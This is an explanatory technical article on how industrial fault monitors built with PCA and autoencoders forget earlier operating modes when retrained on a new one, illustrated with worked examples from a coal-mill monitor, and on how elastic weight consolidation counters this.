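# Catastrophic forgetting in fault-monitoring models retrained on a new operating mode, and elastic weight consolidation as a remedy

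## Monitoring models and operating modes

A fault monitor is a program that compares a plant's sensor readings with readings from normal operation and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Power stations, refineries and chemical works use these programs because a large plant can have thousands of sensors, far more than operators can watch. Most plants also have more than one normal operating mode. A power station, for example, runs at different loads and burns different coals, and a reading that is healthy in one mode may be a sign of trouble in another. If engineers retrain the monitor only on data from a new mode, it often stops working for the earlier ones, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method from neural-network research, counters this by penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for the earlier data.

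### What a monitor learns

*Intelligent Condition Monitoring of Industrial Plants* (Ahang, Charter and colleagues, 2024) defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the plant from its standard behaviour. A fault can be a sudden step, a gradual drift, or a deviation that comes and goes at irregular intervals. Records of faults are scarce and the next fault may resemble none of them, so monitors are usually trained on normal data only. The monitor scores each new sample (one reading from every sensor at one moment) by how far it lies from normal, and raises an alarm when the score passes a control limit. However, it cannot tell a fault from anything else that is new, including a healthy mode that was absent from its training data.

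Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, studied a coal pulverising unit at the Zhoushan power station in Zhejiang, China. A feeder drops raw coal into a mill, a rotary separator holds back the coarse grains, and a stream of heated air, the primary air, carries the powder to the boiler. The powder has to leave with the right fineness and temperature. For faults around the outlet temperature, the researchers monitored nine variables once a minute, including the outlet temperature, the primary air temperature and the pressure of the air and powder mixture. The recorded faults were real: coal dust burning inside the mill, a failed damper on the hot-air line, and an air leak.

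### The PCA monitor

Readings from nine sensors on one mill are correlated, because more coal needs more air and hotter air makes the powder hotter. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses these correlations to describe many sensors with a few directions along which normal data vary most. Engineers have monitored plants with PCA since around 1990, and *Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis* (Melo, Câmara and Pinto, 2024) describes it as the multivariate technique that has received the most attention in the field.

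Centring and scaling come first. From each sensor's readings the engineer subtracts that sensor's mean and then divides by its standard deviation, so that temperatures and pressures count equally whatever their units. The N scaled samples form the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of the m sensors. The covariance matrix of the sensors is then

C = XᵀX / (N − 1)

PCA finds the eigenvectors of C, which are orthogonal directions. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The engineer keeps the l directions with the largest eigenvalues and treats the rest as noise. Melo and colleagues give 90% of the total variance as the usual share to keep, while Zhang and colleagues keep 95%. The kept directions form the columns of the m × l loading matrix P, which satisfies PᵀP = I.

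Now take a new sample x, written as a row of m scaled readings. Its coordinates along the kept directions are xP, and the best reconstruction of the sample from those coordinates is x̂ = xPPᵀ. Two statistics follow:

T² = x P V⁻¹ Pᵀ xᵀ, where V = PᵀXᵀXP / (N − 1)

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖² = x (I − PPᵀ) xᵀ

V is the covariance matrix of the training samples' coordinates. With plain PCA it is diagonal, and T² is the sum of the squared coordinates, each divided by its own variance. Programming the full matrix is still worthwhile, because V may not be diagonal if P comes from anything other than plain PCA on X. T² measures how far the sample lies from the centre of normal data within the kept directions. The squared prediction error (SPE, also written Q) measures how much of the sample those directions do not reproduce.

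T² and SPE detect different faults, as an example with two sensors shows. Suppose the mill's inlet air temperature and its outlet temperature have a correlation of 0.9 in normal running. After scaling, C has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The direction in which both temperatures rise together carries 95% of the variance, and PCA keeps only that direction. If the data are Gaussian and each limit is set so that 1% of normal samples exceed it, the limits are about 6.6 for T² and 0.66 for SPE.

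If both temperatures rise three standard deviations above their means, T² is 18/1.9, or about 9.5, which triggers the alarm. SPE is zero because the two temperatures have kept their usual relationship. If the incoming air is instead one standard deviation warmer than average and the outlet one standard deviation cooler, neither reading is unusual on its own and T² is zero, but SPE is 2, three times its limit. An air leak might produce this pattern, because heat enters but doesn't reach the outlet. Melo and colleagues similarly explain that a rise in T² points to an exaggerated form of familiar variation, while a rise in SPE points to a broken relationship between sensors.

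That leaves the limits. The classical formulas, an F distribution for T² and an approximation from the 1970s for SPE, assume Gaussian data, and plant data often are not. The simple alternative is an empirical quantile: score a set of normal samples, sort the scores, and take the value that 99% of them fall below. Zhang and colleagues use a smoother version, kernel density estimation, which places a small bump K of width h on each of the N observed scores sᵢ and adds the bumps up into a curve:

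f(s) = (1 / Nh) Σᵢ K((s − sᵢ) / h)

The control limit is the point that leaves 1% of the area under the curve to its right.

Two details matter more in practice than the choice of formula. First, P fits its own training data slightly too well, so limits computed on those samples tend to be too low. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) computes them on a separate tuning set instead. Second, an alarm from either statistic counts, so each healthy sample has two chances to cause a false alarm. The same paper therefore halves the false alarm rate allowed for each statistic, using a 99.5% limit for each to get an overall rate of 1%. At one sample a minute, even a 1% rate produces about 14 false alarms a day.

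The finished monitor consists of P, V, two limits, and a mean and standard deviation for each sensor. For nine sensors, that is fewer than 200 numbers.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, can do the same job. Its encoder compresses the sample x into a short list of numbers, and its decoder uses that list to build a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared difference between x and x̂ on normal data. The score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², which is SPE with a nonlinear x̂. PCA is the case where the encoder multiplies by P and the decoder by Pᵀ. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) uses a typical design, in which 52 sensor values pass through layers of 128 and 64 units down to 32 numbers and back out, with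 a limit at the 95th percentile of the error. That network has roughly 34,000 weights, while a PCA loading matrix for the same sensors has at most 2,704 entries.

An autoencoder's extra flexibility does not always make it a better monitor than PCA. Mukherjee, Soderstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring*, tested both on 63 days of data from a working olefins plant, which makes ethylene and propylene, and the autoencoder did no better. Both models' errors jumped at a shutdown and the start-up after it, but neither gave a clear signal at smaller events, such as a cut in the production rate or a cold spell in one unit. The test was hard because the team scored day-long windows, and one of the events lasted 40 minutes.

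### Measuring a monitor

Three metrics measure how well a monitor works. The fault detection rate is the share of faulty samples that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of normal samples that raise one. The detection delay is the number of samples between the start of a fault and the first alarm.

Suppose the coal mill is sampled once a minute for two days, giving 2,880 samples, and a fault begins 200 minutes before the end. Of the 2,680 normal samples, 27 exceed the limit, so the false alarm rate is 1.0%. The first four faulty samples stay under the limit, so the detection delay is 4 minutes. Six later ones also stay under it, so the fault detection rate is 190/200, or 95%.

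The first two rates mean little separately, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every sample detects 100% of faults with no delay but is useless. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues leave the detection delay blank for most monitors with very high false alarm rates. Most of the monitoring literature uses FDR for fault detection rate, but in the tables of Ahang and colleagues it means false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. In the example above, that would be 27 out of 217, or about 12%.

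### Why plants have several modes

PCA monitoring assumes, among other things, that the data come from a steady process, according to Melo and colleagues. Many plants are steady for days or weeks and then shift. In *Progressive anchoring-driven consistent dual reconstruction for cross-domain open-mode process monitoring*, Deng, Chen and colleagues explain that when raw material, product quality or energy use changes, engineers adjust the set points, the target values that the controllers hold, and the plant settles at a new operating point. Zhang and colleagues add maintenance to the causes. At Zhoushan the causes are the type of coal and the load on the generating unit, and *Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring* (2021) reports that both change frequently.

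When a plant enters a new mode, the means and spreads of its sensors shift. A different coal, for instance, needs a different outlet temperature and separator speed. The old means and spreads are easy to replace. Zhang and colleagues assume that the plant is healthy when it enters a mode, take a few normal samples at the start, and compute a new mean and standard deviation for each sensor. The correlations between sensors, which P encodes, can also shift. Estimating P takes much more data, because nine sensors have nine means but 36 pairwise correlations. For separator faults, Zhang and colleagues trained on two days of normal samples from the first mode and half a day from the second.

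Few companies publish plant data, so most comparisons of methods use a simulation, the Tennessee Eastman process. The Eastman Chemical Company built it to resemble one of its plants, with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper that turn four gases into two liquid products, G and H. Ahang and colleagues count 41 measured variables, 12 manipulated variables and 21 standard faults, of which numbers 3, 9 and 15 are known to be hard to detect. The simulation suits research on modes because it has six, which differ in the mass ratio of G to H and in the production rate. Mode 1 makes equal parts of G and H, mode 3 makes 90% G and mode 5 makes 90% H. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) reports that an extended data set has 500 runs of each of 28 faults in each of the six modes, or 84,000 simulations.

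Good results on this benchmark deserve some suspicion. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) criticizes its data for being essentially deterministic with added noise. The review *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* (2025) lists overreliance on it as one reason academic methods seldom reach real plants.

### Three ways to handle a new mode

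Suppose the mill has a working monitor for one coal and the station switches to another. The engineers can retrain on the stored data from the old mode together with the new data, which gives them one model that covers both. But the archive grows with every mode, and each new mode requires a full refit. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a heavy burden on storage and computing. That is hard to believe for their own mill, where nine readings a minute for a year take up less than 40 megabytes. PCA can also recompute P from just the number of samples, the means and the covariance matrix of each mode, although the control limits do require actual samples. The burden is more serious for a large neural network on a plant with thousands of sensors.

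Another drawback of pooling is that a model fitted to several modes at once accepts a wider range of readings as normal. On Tennessee Eastman modes 1, 3 and 5, Islam and Carden's pooled autoencoder reached an F1 score (a balance of missed faults against false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.46, against an average of 0.53 for separate models. Just-in-time learning, a variant of pooling, instead fetches archived samples similar to the current one and fits a small model to them on the spot. It needs still more memory and computing, according to *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), and it may break down in a mode that the archive does not contain.

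A model bank keeps a separate monitoring model for each mode, with a rule that picks which to use. Storage is negligible for PCA, at fewer than 200 numbers per mode for the mill, and adding a mode does not change the existing models. Deng and colleagues note that computing time grows with the number of models. The main requirement is knowing the current mode, which is harder at some plants than at others. Islam and Carden rely on explicit product labels. At Zhoushan the coal schedule is available in advance, which helps. The coal feed rate, the obvious automatic indicator, works only while the type of coal stays the same, because two coals fed at the same rate can need different outlet temperatures. Software can sometimes find the modes automatically. *Adaptive process monitoring for multimode industrial processes through machine learning* describes a refinery system that detects change points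 and sorts the data into modes, though its models predict a process variable and do not raise fault alarms.

The remaining option is to update the existing model with the new mode's data and discard the old data. This needs no archive, only one fit on a small data set, and no rule for choosing among models. Some knowledge of the mode is still necessary because the means and standard deviations must change with it. This option needs the fewest resources of the three, and it may be the only one available to a plant that no longer has its old data. But a plain PCA refit computes P from the new covariance matrix alone, so when the station returns to its first coal, the monitor tests healthy samples against the correlations of the second.

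## Why retraining on a new mode ruins detection in the old one

When engineers refit plain PCA on the second coal, the new loading matrix P is the one with l orthonormal columns that maximizes the captured variance, tr(PᵀCP). C now comes from the second coal alone, so no term in this problem depends on the first. The refit also doesn't start from the old P, so the new P resembles the old one only as far as the two coals resemble each other.

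A neural network loses the old mode more gradually. Training on the first mode lowers a loss L₁, the average reconstruction error on that mode's normal data, until the weights θ settle near a minimum θ*. Retraining starts from θ* and repeats the step

θ ← θ − η ∇L₂(θ)

where η is a small step size and ∇L₂ is the gradient of the loss on the second mode's data. L₁ has no place in this formula. But the same weights reconstruct both modes, so every step that improves the second also changes the reconstruction of the first, and nothing pushes back when the change does harm.

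How much harm depends on where the weights go. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, define forgetting as the rise in the old loss after the weights have moved by some total amount Δ. Since θ* is a minimum of L₁, the gradient of L₁ is zero there, and for small changes the first term that counts is quadratic:

L₁(θ* + Δ) − L₁(θ*) ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L₁ at θ*. The weights can move far in directions where H is small with almost no effect on the old mode, but a short move in a direction where H is large is enough to ruin detection in that mode. Steps on L₂ don't depend on H, so they move the weights in harmful directions as readily as in harmless ones.

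### An example with two sensors

Suppose two sensors rise and fall together in both modes, but in different proportions. Healthy readings spread with a standard deviation of 3 along the direction (0.8, 0.6) in mode 1 and along (0.6, 0.8) in mode 2, about 16° apart. Each sensor also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the monitor keeps one direction.

This two-sensor example centres the readings on each mode's own mean but, unlike normal practice, keeps them in fixed units instead of dividing each sensor by its standard deviation in each mode. Because the two sensors are positively correlated, that scaling would make both modes vary along the same diagonal. With more sensors, the correlations can still differ between modes after scaling, and the example uses fixed units to represent that difference.

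After training on mode 1, P is (0.8, 0.6)ᵀ, and SPE is the squared distance of a reading from the line in that direction. For healthy mode-1 readings, this distance comes only from noise, so the 99% limit on SPE is 0.1² × 6.63, or 0.066, which corresponds to a distance of 0.258. A fault of size 1 at right angles to the line raises the first sensor by 0.6 and lowers the second by 0.8. The distance becomes about 1, give or take 0.1, so the monitor detects practically all faulty samples.

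The engineers then refit the model on mode 2, which changes P to (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ. The limit stays at 0.066 because the noise is the same. The plant later returns to mode 1 and produces an ordinary reading of (2.4, 1.8), one standard deviation along the mode-1 direction. Its coordinate on the new direction is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.88, its reconstruction is (1.73, 2.30), and its SPE is 0.71, more than ten times the limit.

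In general, a healthy mode-1 reading at position t along its own line lies 0.28t away from the new one, where 0.28 is the sine of the angle between them. Adding the noise, the distance has a standard deviation of

√(0.28² × 3² + 0.1²) = 0.846

The false alarm rate is the chance that a normal variable with this spread falls more than 0.258 from zero, which is 76%, up from 1% before the refit. At one sample a minute, false alarms rise from 14 a day to about 1,100. T² does not reveal the problem, since its false alarm rate is only 0.7%, because the readings lie about as far along the new direction as mode-2 readings do.

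Much smaller changes also cause false alarms. If the refit turned the kept direction by only 5°, 36% of healthy mode-1 samples would trigger an alarm, and with a 2° turn 7.5% would. The alarm limit is tight because the noise is small, and the plant's large normal swings magnify any error in direction.

### Parameters, scaling and limits

Along with P, the refit replaces the control limits and the means and standard deviations used for scaling. Any one of these changes can cause false alarms on its own.

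Suppose the model in the example keeps the correct mode-1 direction but uses the first sensor's mean from mode 2, which is off by one unit. Every reading then shifts 0.6 away from the line, and more than 99.9% of healthy samples raise an alarm. Using the SPE limit from mode 2 has a smaller effect. If mode 2 had half the sensor noise, its limit would be a quarter as large, and 20% of healthy mode-1 samples would exceed it even with the correct direction and means.

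Engineers can easily correct the means with a few healthy samples from the returning mode, and the control limits with a longer run of them. A wrong loading matrix is harder to correct, though operators see the same stream of false alarms. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the data when the old mode returned, but an ordinary PCA model refitted on the new mode still raised false alarms on about 44% of the old mode's healthy samples.

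Operators would naturally respond to these false alarms by loosening the limit. To bring mode-1 false alarms back to 1% in the example, they must raise the permitted distance from 0.258 to 2.18, which makes the SPE limit 72 times as large. A fault of size 1 now moves a reading only 0.96 away from the new line, while normal mode-1 readings already scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 0.846. The monitor therefore detects only 7.5% of the faulty samples, down from nearly all of them. To be detected 95% of the time, a fault would have to reach size 3.7, compared with 0.42 under the original monitor.

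Loosening the limit to stop alarms in the old mode also prevents SPE from detecting small faults in mode 2 if the same limit applies there. A fault of size 1 at right angles to the mode-2 line produces a distance of about 1, far below the limit of 2.18, so the monitor misses it every time.

Forgetting therefore usually appears first as false alarms, and becomes missed faults when operators loosen the limit. The exception is a mode 1 fault that pushes the readings along (0.6, 0.8). It adds nothing to the new SPE, because that direction is part of normal variation in the refitted monitor. The original monitor would detect such a fault of size 3 almost every time, but after the refit, SPE raises alarms at the same rate with the fault as without it.

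### What happens inside a neural network

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, showed that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on another forgot much of what they had learned from the first, even when the new data were few. According to *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1984 that the many small parameter changes made for new data might cancel out in their effect on the old. The early researchers' explanation for the forgetting is still the usual one, given in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) as new information overwriting weights that carry important information for the first task.

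Later work looked at where in a deep network forgetting happens. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split a set of ten kinds of small photographs into two tasks of five kinds each and trained three types of image network on one task and then the other. When they compared each layer's output before and after the second task, the layers near the input had hardly changed, while those near the output had changed a great deal. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task did little harm to accuracy on that task, and resetting the highest layers to their earlier values brought back much of the accuracy on the first.

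Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, put numbers on the pattern. They trained an 18-layer network on ten tasks in a row, each with ten kinds of photograph, and used no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task was 54.8% when the network had just learned it and exactly zero after the tenth. Then they froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each of its four blocks, using first-task data, to measure how much useful information was left:

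| Block | After the first task | After the tenth task | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 64.5% | 66.7% | 103% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% | 104% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% | 100% |
| 4 (nearest the output) | 61.6% | 46.8% | 76% |

Replacing only the network's final layer with a new one trained on first-task data raised accuracy from zero to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) reports the same division between stable early layers and vulnerable late ones across all ten tasks.

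Trivedi and Melwani overgeneralize when they conclude that the knowledge mostly survives and the network has only lost access to it. Guessing among the ten old classes would score 10%, so a score of zero means that the final layer had stopped choosing old classes at all, a failure particular to classifiers. The recovery also needed old data, which a plant may not have kept.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) recovered much less accuracy in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. They trained a small Vision Transformer, a different type of image network, on five tasks and tracked the internal directions that encoded each task's most useful features. They then rebuilt each task's final layer to fit the new positions of those directions. This restored accuracy for the first task but barely helped the others, and the researchers suspect that the features themselves had faded. Earlier layers gained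 capacity for old features as training went on, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues had found those layers stable. The experiment was small, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

Early layers contribute little to forgetting because their weights move little, probably since they extract simple patterns that suit both tasks. But changing those weights can raise the loss far more than an equal change in the late layers. In a trained 50-layer image network, Moser and colleagues found that the loss's largest curvature, measured as the largest eigenvalue of each layer's part of H, was 3,167 in the first stage and 23.5 in the output layer.

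How far this applies to fault monitors is uncertain. A PCA monitor has only one layer of parameters, and a refit replaces all of it. A monitoring autoencoder has a few layers and does not classify. The closest industrial evidence comes from *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, which studied a network that predicts the pressure drop of flue gas across an air preheater in a 660 MW coal plant. After updates on April data, the weights of the last layer had spread out. The researchers tested the updated networks only on later April data, not on the January data used for the original training, so the study does not measure forgetting.

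### Does it help if the modes are alike?

Ramasesh and colleagues found that a network forgets most when the new data differ moderately from the old. They trained a network on one pair of image classes, then on mixtures of the old data with a very different pair, and forgetting was greatest at intermediate proportions. They explain this with a simplified network in which only the final layer learns. Training it on a new sample changes the output for an old one in proportion to the overlap between the two samples' features. The output does not change if the features do not overlap, and the change does no harm if the tasks are identical. Forgetting occurs between these extremes, where the tasks share features but need different outputs from them.

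Lee and colleagues derived the same result mathematically for tasks that depend on similar features. However, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which the effect of task similarity varied with the type of activation function.

Two papers from 2026 found that forgetting rose steadily as tasks became less similar, instead of peaking at intermediate similarity. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) trained a network on six tasks in sequence, passing over each task's data once. In one version, the tasks used images of handwritten digits, and they shuffled a chosen share of the pixels in the last task relative to the first. Backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks caused by later training, was +0.6 points with no shuffling, −4.5 with 40% of the pixels shuffled and −5.5 with all of them shuffled,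 where negative values mean forgetting. Photographs gave the same ordering. Three levels of similarity could easily miss a peak between them, and the theory in the paper gives only upper bounds, which Cao, Cheng and Shen acknowledge cannot capture one. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) changed a second task step by step from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. Forgetting rose along the way, and the gradients of the two tasks pointed in increasingly opposite directions.

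These results conflict less than they seem to, because "dissimilar" can describe either a task that reverses the correct response to the same inputs or an unrelated task that uses different features. Masip and colleagues separate the two cases in a small mathematical model. A feature that is inactive in the new data gets no gradient and stays unchanged, unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Forgetting is worst when old features are active in the new data but contribute to the output in a conflicting way.

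An industrial plant is usually closer to the conflicting case. Every mode uses the same sensors, and their readings vary in every mode, but the relationships between them differ. Forgetting is likely to grow as the correlations of two modes become more different, as it does in the two-sensor example. There, the false alarm rate in mode 1 rises from 1% when the directions coincide to 76% at 16° and 93% at a right angle. It does not fall again as the directions approach a right angle, because the monitor can store only one direction and so cannot keep the old one alongside the new.

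More new data can also worsen forgetting, at least in networks trained by gradient steps. When Cao and colleagues raised the number of samples per task from 1,500 to 5,000, final accuracy on the digit tasks fell from 72.5% to 57.9%, and backward transfer on the photographs went from −18 to −25 points. More data in a single pass means more steps, and each step can move the weights further from the old solution. So collecting a longer record of the new mode before retraining, which is usually good practice, can make the model forget more of the old mode.

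### Testing a monitor for forgetting

Engineers who monitor only the current mode will not notice forgetting until the old mode returns. To detect it earlier, they should keep a set of normal and faulty test data from every mode out of training. A day of normal samples is enough to reveal a rise in false alarms from 1% to 3%, but samples from several days are better because neighbouring minutes resemble each other. If no fault has been recorded, engineers can add an artificial one. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, added 0.1 to one variable of their simulated process from the 501st sample onwards.

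After every update, the engineers score the test data of every mode, not just the newest, with the scaling that the monitor would use in operation. A useful addition to the false alarm and detection rates is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and it does not depend on any limit. For the two-sensor monitor, using SPE and a fault of size 1 at right angles to each mode's own line, the table looks like this:

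| Mode and score | Trained on mode 1 | Refitted on mode 2 | Refitted, with loosened limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1, false alarms | 1% | 76% | 1% |
| Mode 1, faults detected | 100% | 87% | 7.5% |
| Mode 1, AUROC | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mode 2, false alarms | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| Mode 2, faults detected | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Mode 2, AUROC | 1.00 after refit, 0.67 before | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The forgetting measure condenses such a table into one number per mode. Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, a comparison of methods for visual inspection in factories, define it as

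fⱼ = max aₜ,ⱼ − a_T,ⱼ (the maximum runs over the updates t before the last one, T)

where aₜ,ⱼ is the score on mode j after update t. In words, it is the best earlier score minus the present score. The average over all modes but the newest gives a single figure for the monitor. A positive value means forgetting and a negative one means that later training helped. With AUROC as the score, the refit in the example has a forgetting measure of 1.00 − 0.67 = 0.33 for mode 1. With the fault detection rate it would be only 0.13, which hides most of the damage, because the refitted monitor raises an alarm on most samples, faulty or not.

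A low forgetting measure can also be misleading. One inspection method in Weatherly and Lin's comparison scored just 0.012 on this measure for a standard set of product images, but its final AUROC was 0.500, so it had learned nothing it could forget. The forgetting measure should therefore be reported with the final scores and the scores of a model trained on each mode alone. If that single-mode model misses the same fault, the cause is a hard fault or a weak method, not forgetting. The survey *Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) also recommends comparisons with plain retraining on new data only, training on all data so far, and simple replay. Plain retraining shows how much forgetting there is to prevent, and the survey warns that some benchmarks use tasks too similar to show much forgetting.

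The table also helps to identify the cause when false alarms in an old mode have risen even though the engineers have recomputed its means and standard deviations. If the AUROC is unchanged, the scores still separate faulty samples from normal ones, and new limits will solve the problem. This happens in the example when mode 2 has half the noise: 20% of healthy mode-1 samples raise an alarm, but the AUROC remains 1.00. If the AUROC has also fallen, the update has damaged the parameters, and any limit that stops the false alarms will also let faults through.

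## How the elastic weight consolidation penalty works

With plain retraining, the model forgets the old mode because the training steps don't account for the old loss L₁. Minimizing L₁ and L₂ together would address this, but computing L₁ requires the old data, which the plant may no longer have. EWC therefore adds a substitute for L₁ to the training loss. The substitute needs only two stored numbers for each parameter: its value at the end of training on mode 1, and a measure of how much the model's performance on mode 1 depends on it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues derived this substitute from Bayes' rule in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017).

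### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable parameters given the data, so the loss must be a negative log probability. The reconstruction loss meets this requirement if the errors x − x̂ behave like Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every sensor. The negative log probability of one sample is then ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. In this section, L₁ and L₂ are the averages of that quantity over the N₁ samples of mode 1 (the data set D₁) and the N₂ samples of mode 2 (D₂).

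Bayes' rule gives the probability of the parameters after the model has seen the first mode, called the posterior:

p(θ | D₁) ∝ p(D₁ | θ) p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(θ) is the prior, the probability of the parameters before any data. When mode 2 arrives, the posterior from mode 1 takes over the role of the prior:

p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) p(θ | D₁)

This step assumes that the two data sets are independent once θ is fixed. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

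−log p(θ | D₁, D₂) = N₂L₂(θ) − log p(θ | D₁) + constant

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues mistakenly wrote the constant as log p(D₂) instead of log p(D₂ | D₁). This error does not affect training, because neither term depends on θ.

Everything that mode 1 contributes is now in −log p(θ | D₁). Up to a constant, this term equals N₁L₁(θ) − log p(θ), so an exact value at a new θ would still take the old data. The Laplace approximation, which replaces a probability distribution with a Gaussian around its peak, removes that need. It expands the term around the old minimum θ*, where the gradient is zero. EWC also ignores the prior p(θ), which leaves

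−log p(θ | D₁) ≈ (N₁/2) (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant

Apart from the factor N₁, this is the earlier quadratic formula for the rise in the old loss, with the same matrix H of second derivatives. The corresponding probability distribution is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance (N₁H)⁻¹. It is narrow in directions where the old loss curves sharply, because the mode-1 data determined the parameters precisely there.

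Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so EWC replaces H with the Fisher information matrix F. This is the average of ggᵀ over the samples, where g is the gradient of log p(x | θ) at θ*. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) shows that the two matrices agree if the samples follow the model's own distribution p. The second derivative of −log p is ggᵀ − ∇²p/p. Under that condition, the last term averages to the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Real samples come from the plant, not from p, so F approximates H only as well as the old model fits the old data.

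Computing F also requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. F has no negative eigenvalues, so moving away from θ* can never make the penalty negative.

The remaining difficulty is the size of F. For an autoencoder with 34,000 weights, F has about 1.16 billion entries and takes up 4.6 gigabytes in single precision. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ per parameter, and treats every other entry as zero. A small PCA monitor does not need this approximation. If the mill's monitor keeps three principal directions across nine sensors, P has 27 entries and the full F has 729.

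### The loss and its symbols

Dividing everything by N₂ and allowing a free factor λ gives the loss that EWC minimizes on the new mode's data:

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L₂ is the ordinary training loss on mode 2, and the sum runs over all parameters. θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θ*ᵢ is its value after training on mode 1, and Fᵢ is its importance to mode 1. Both θ*ᵢ and Fᵢ stay fixed during the update. Researchers compute Fᵢ in several ways, with different results. The penalty strength λ sets how much the old mode counts relative to the new one.

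Strictly following Bayes' rule would mean setting λ to N₁/N₂, which is 4 for the separator faults at Zhoushan, where the first mode had four times as much data as the second. In practice engineers tune λ, partly because the Laplace approximation tends to be overconfident on finite data, as Huszár notes, and tuning can compensate.

The penalty costs little. With it, the gradient step for parameter i becomes

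θᵢ ← θᵢ − η [∂L₂/∂θᵢ + λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)]

The second term in the brackets is the only change from plain retraining, and it adds a subtraction and a multiplication for each parameter. Training has to hold each parameter's current value, old value and importance in memory.

### Springs and synapses

The penalty has the same form as the energy stored in a set of springs. A spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance d stores energy ½kd² and pulls back with force kd. In the EWC loss, a spring of stiffness λFᵢ in effect attaches each parameter to its old value. Training on mode 2 pulls the parameters towards new values until the springs balance the pull. Parameters that mattered little to mode 1 have weak springs and move almost freely.

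The word "elastic" comes from these springs, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2017), an article for general readers. "Consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some synapses between its neurons grow stronger, and the tiny protrusions that carry them, dendritic spines, swell. The swollen spines persist for months, even while the mouse learns other things. If researchers selectively erase them, the mouse loses the skill. Neuroscientists call this protection of useful connections synaptic consolidation, and EWC protects useful weights in a network in a similar way. The analogy is loose because synapses in the brain can lose their protection, whereas EWC's springs only get stiffer.

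### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters. Its loss on the old mode has its minimum at (1, 1), with curvature 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. Its loss on the new mode has its minimum at (3, 3), with curvature 1 for both:

L₁ = ½ [10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]

L₂ = ½ [(θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)²]

Plain retraining moves the model to (3, 3), where the loss is zero on the new operating mode and 20.2 on the old one. The first parameter accounts for 20.0 of that 20.2.

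EWC uses the curvatures 10 and 0.1 as importances. Each parameter then settles at a weighted average of its old and new optimum:

θᵢ = (3 + λFᵢ) / (1 + λFᵢ)

With λ = 1 the first parameter ends at 13/11, or 1.18, and the second at 3.1/1.1, or 2.82. The old loss is 0.33 and the new loss is 1.67.

A simpler method would put the same penalty on every parameter. A fair comparison uses a uniform penalty of 5.05, the average of 10 and 0.1. Both parameters then end at 1.33, the old loss is 0.55 and the new loss is 2.79, so the uniform penalty does worse on both modes.

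| Update | Parameters | Old-mode loss | New-mode loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining (λ = 0) | (3.00, 3.00) | 20.2 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | (2.00, 2.98) | 5.20 | 0.50 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.18, 2.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | (1.02, 2.00) | 0.05 | 2.46 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | (1.00, 1.18) | 0.002 | 3.65 |
| Old model unchanged (λ → ∞) | (1.00, 1.00) | 0 | 4.00 |
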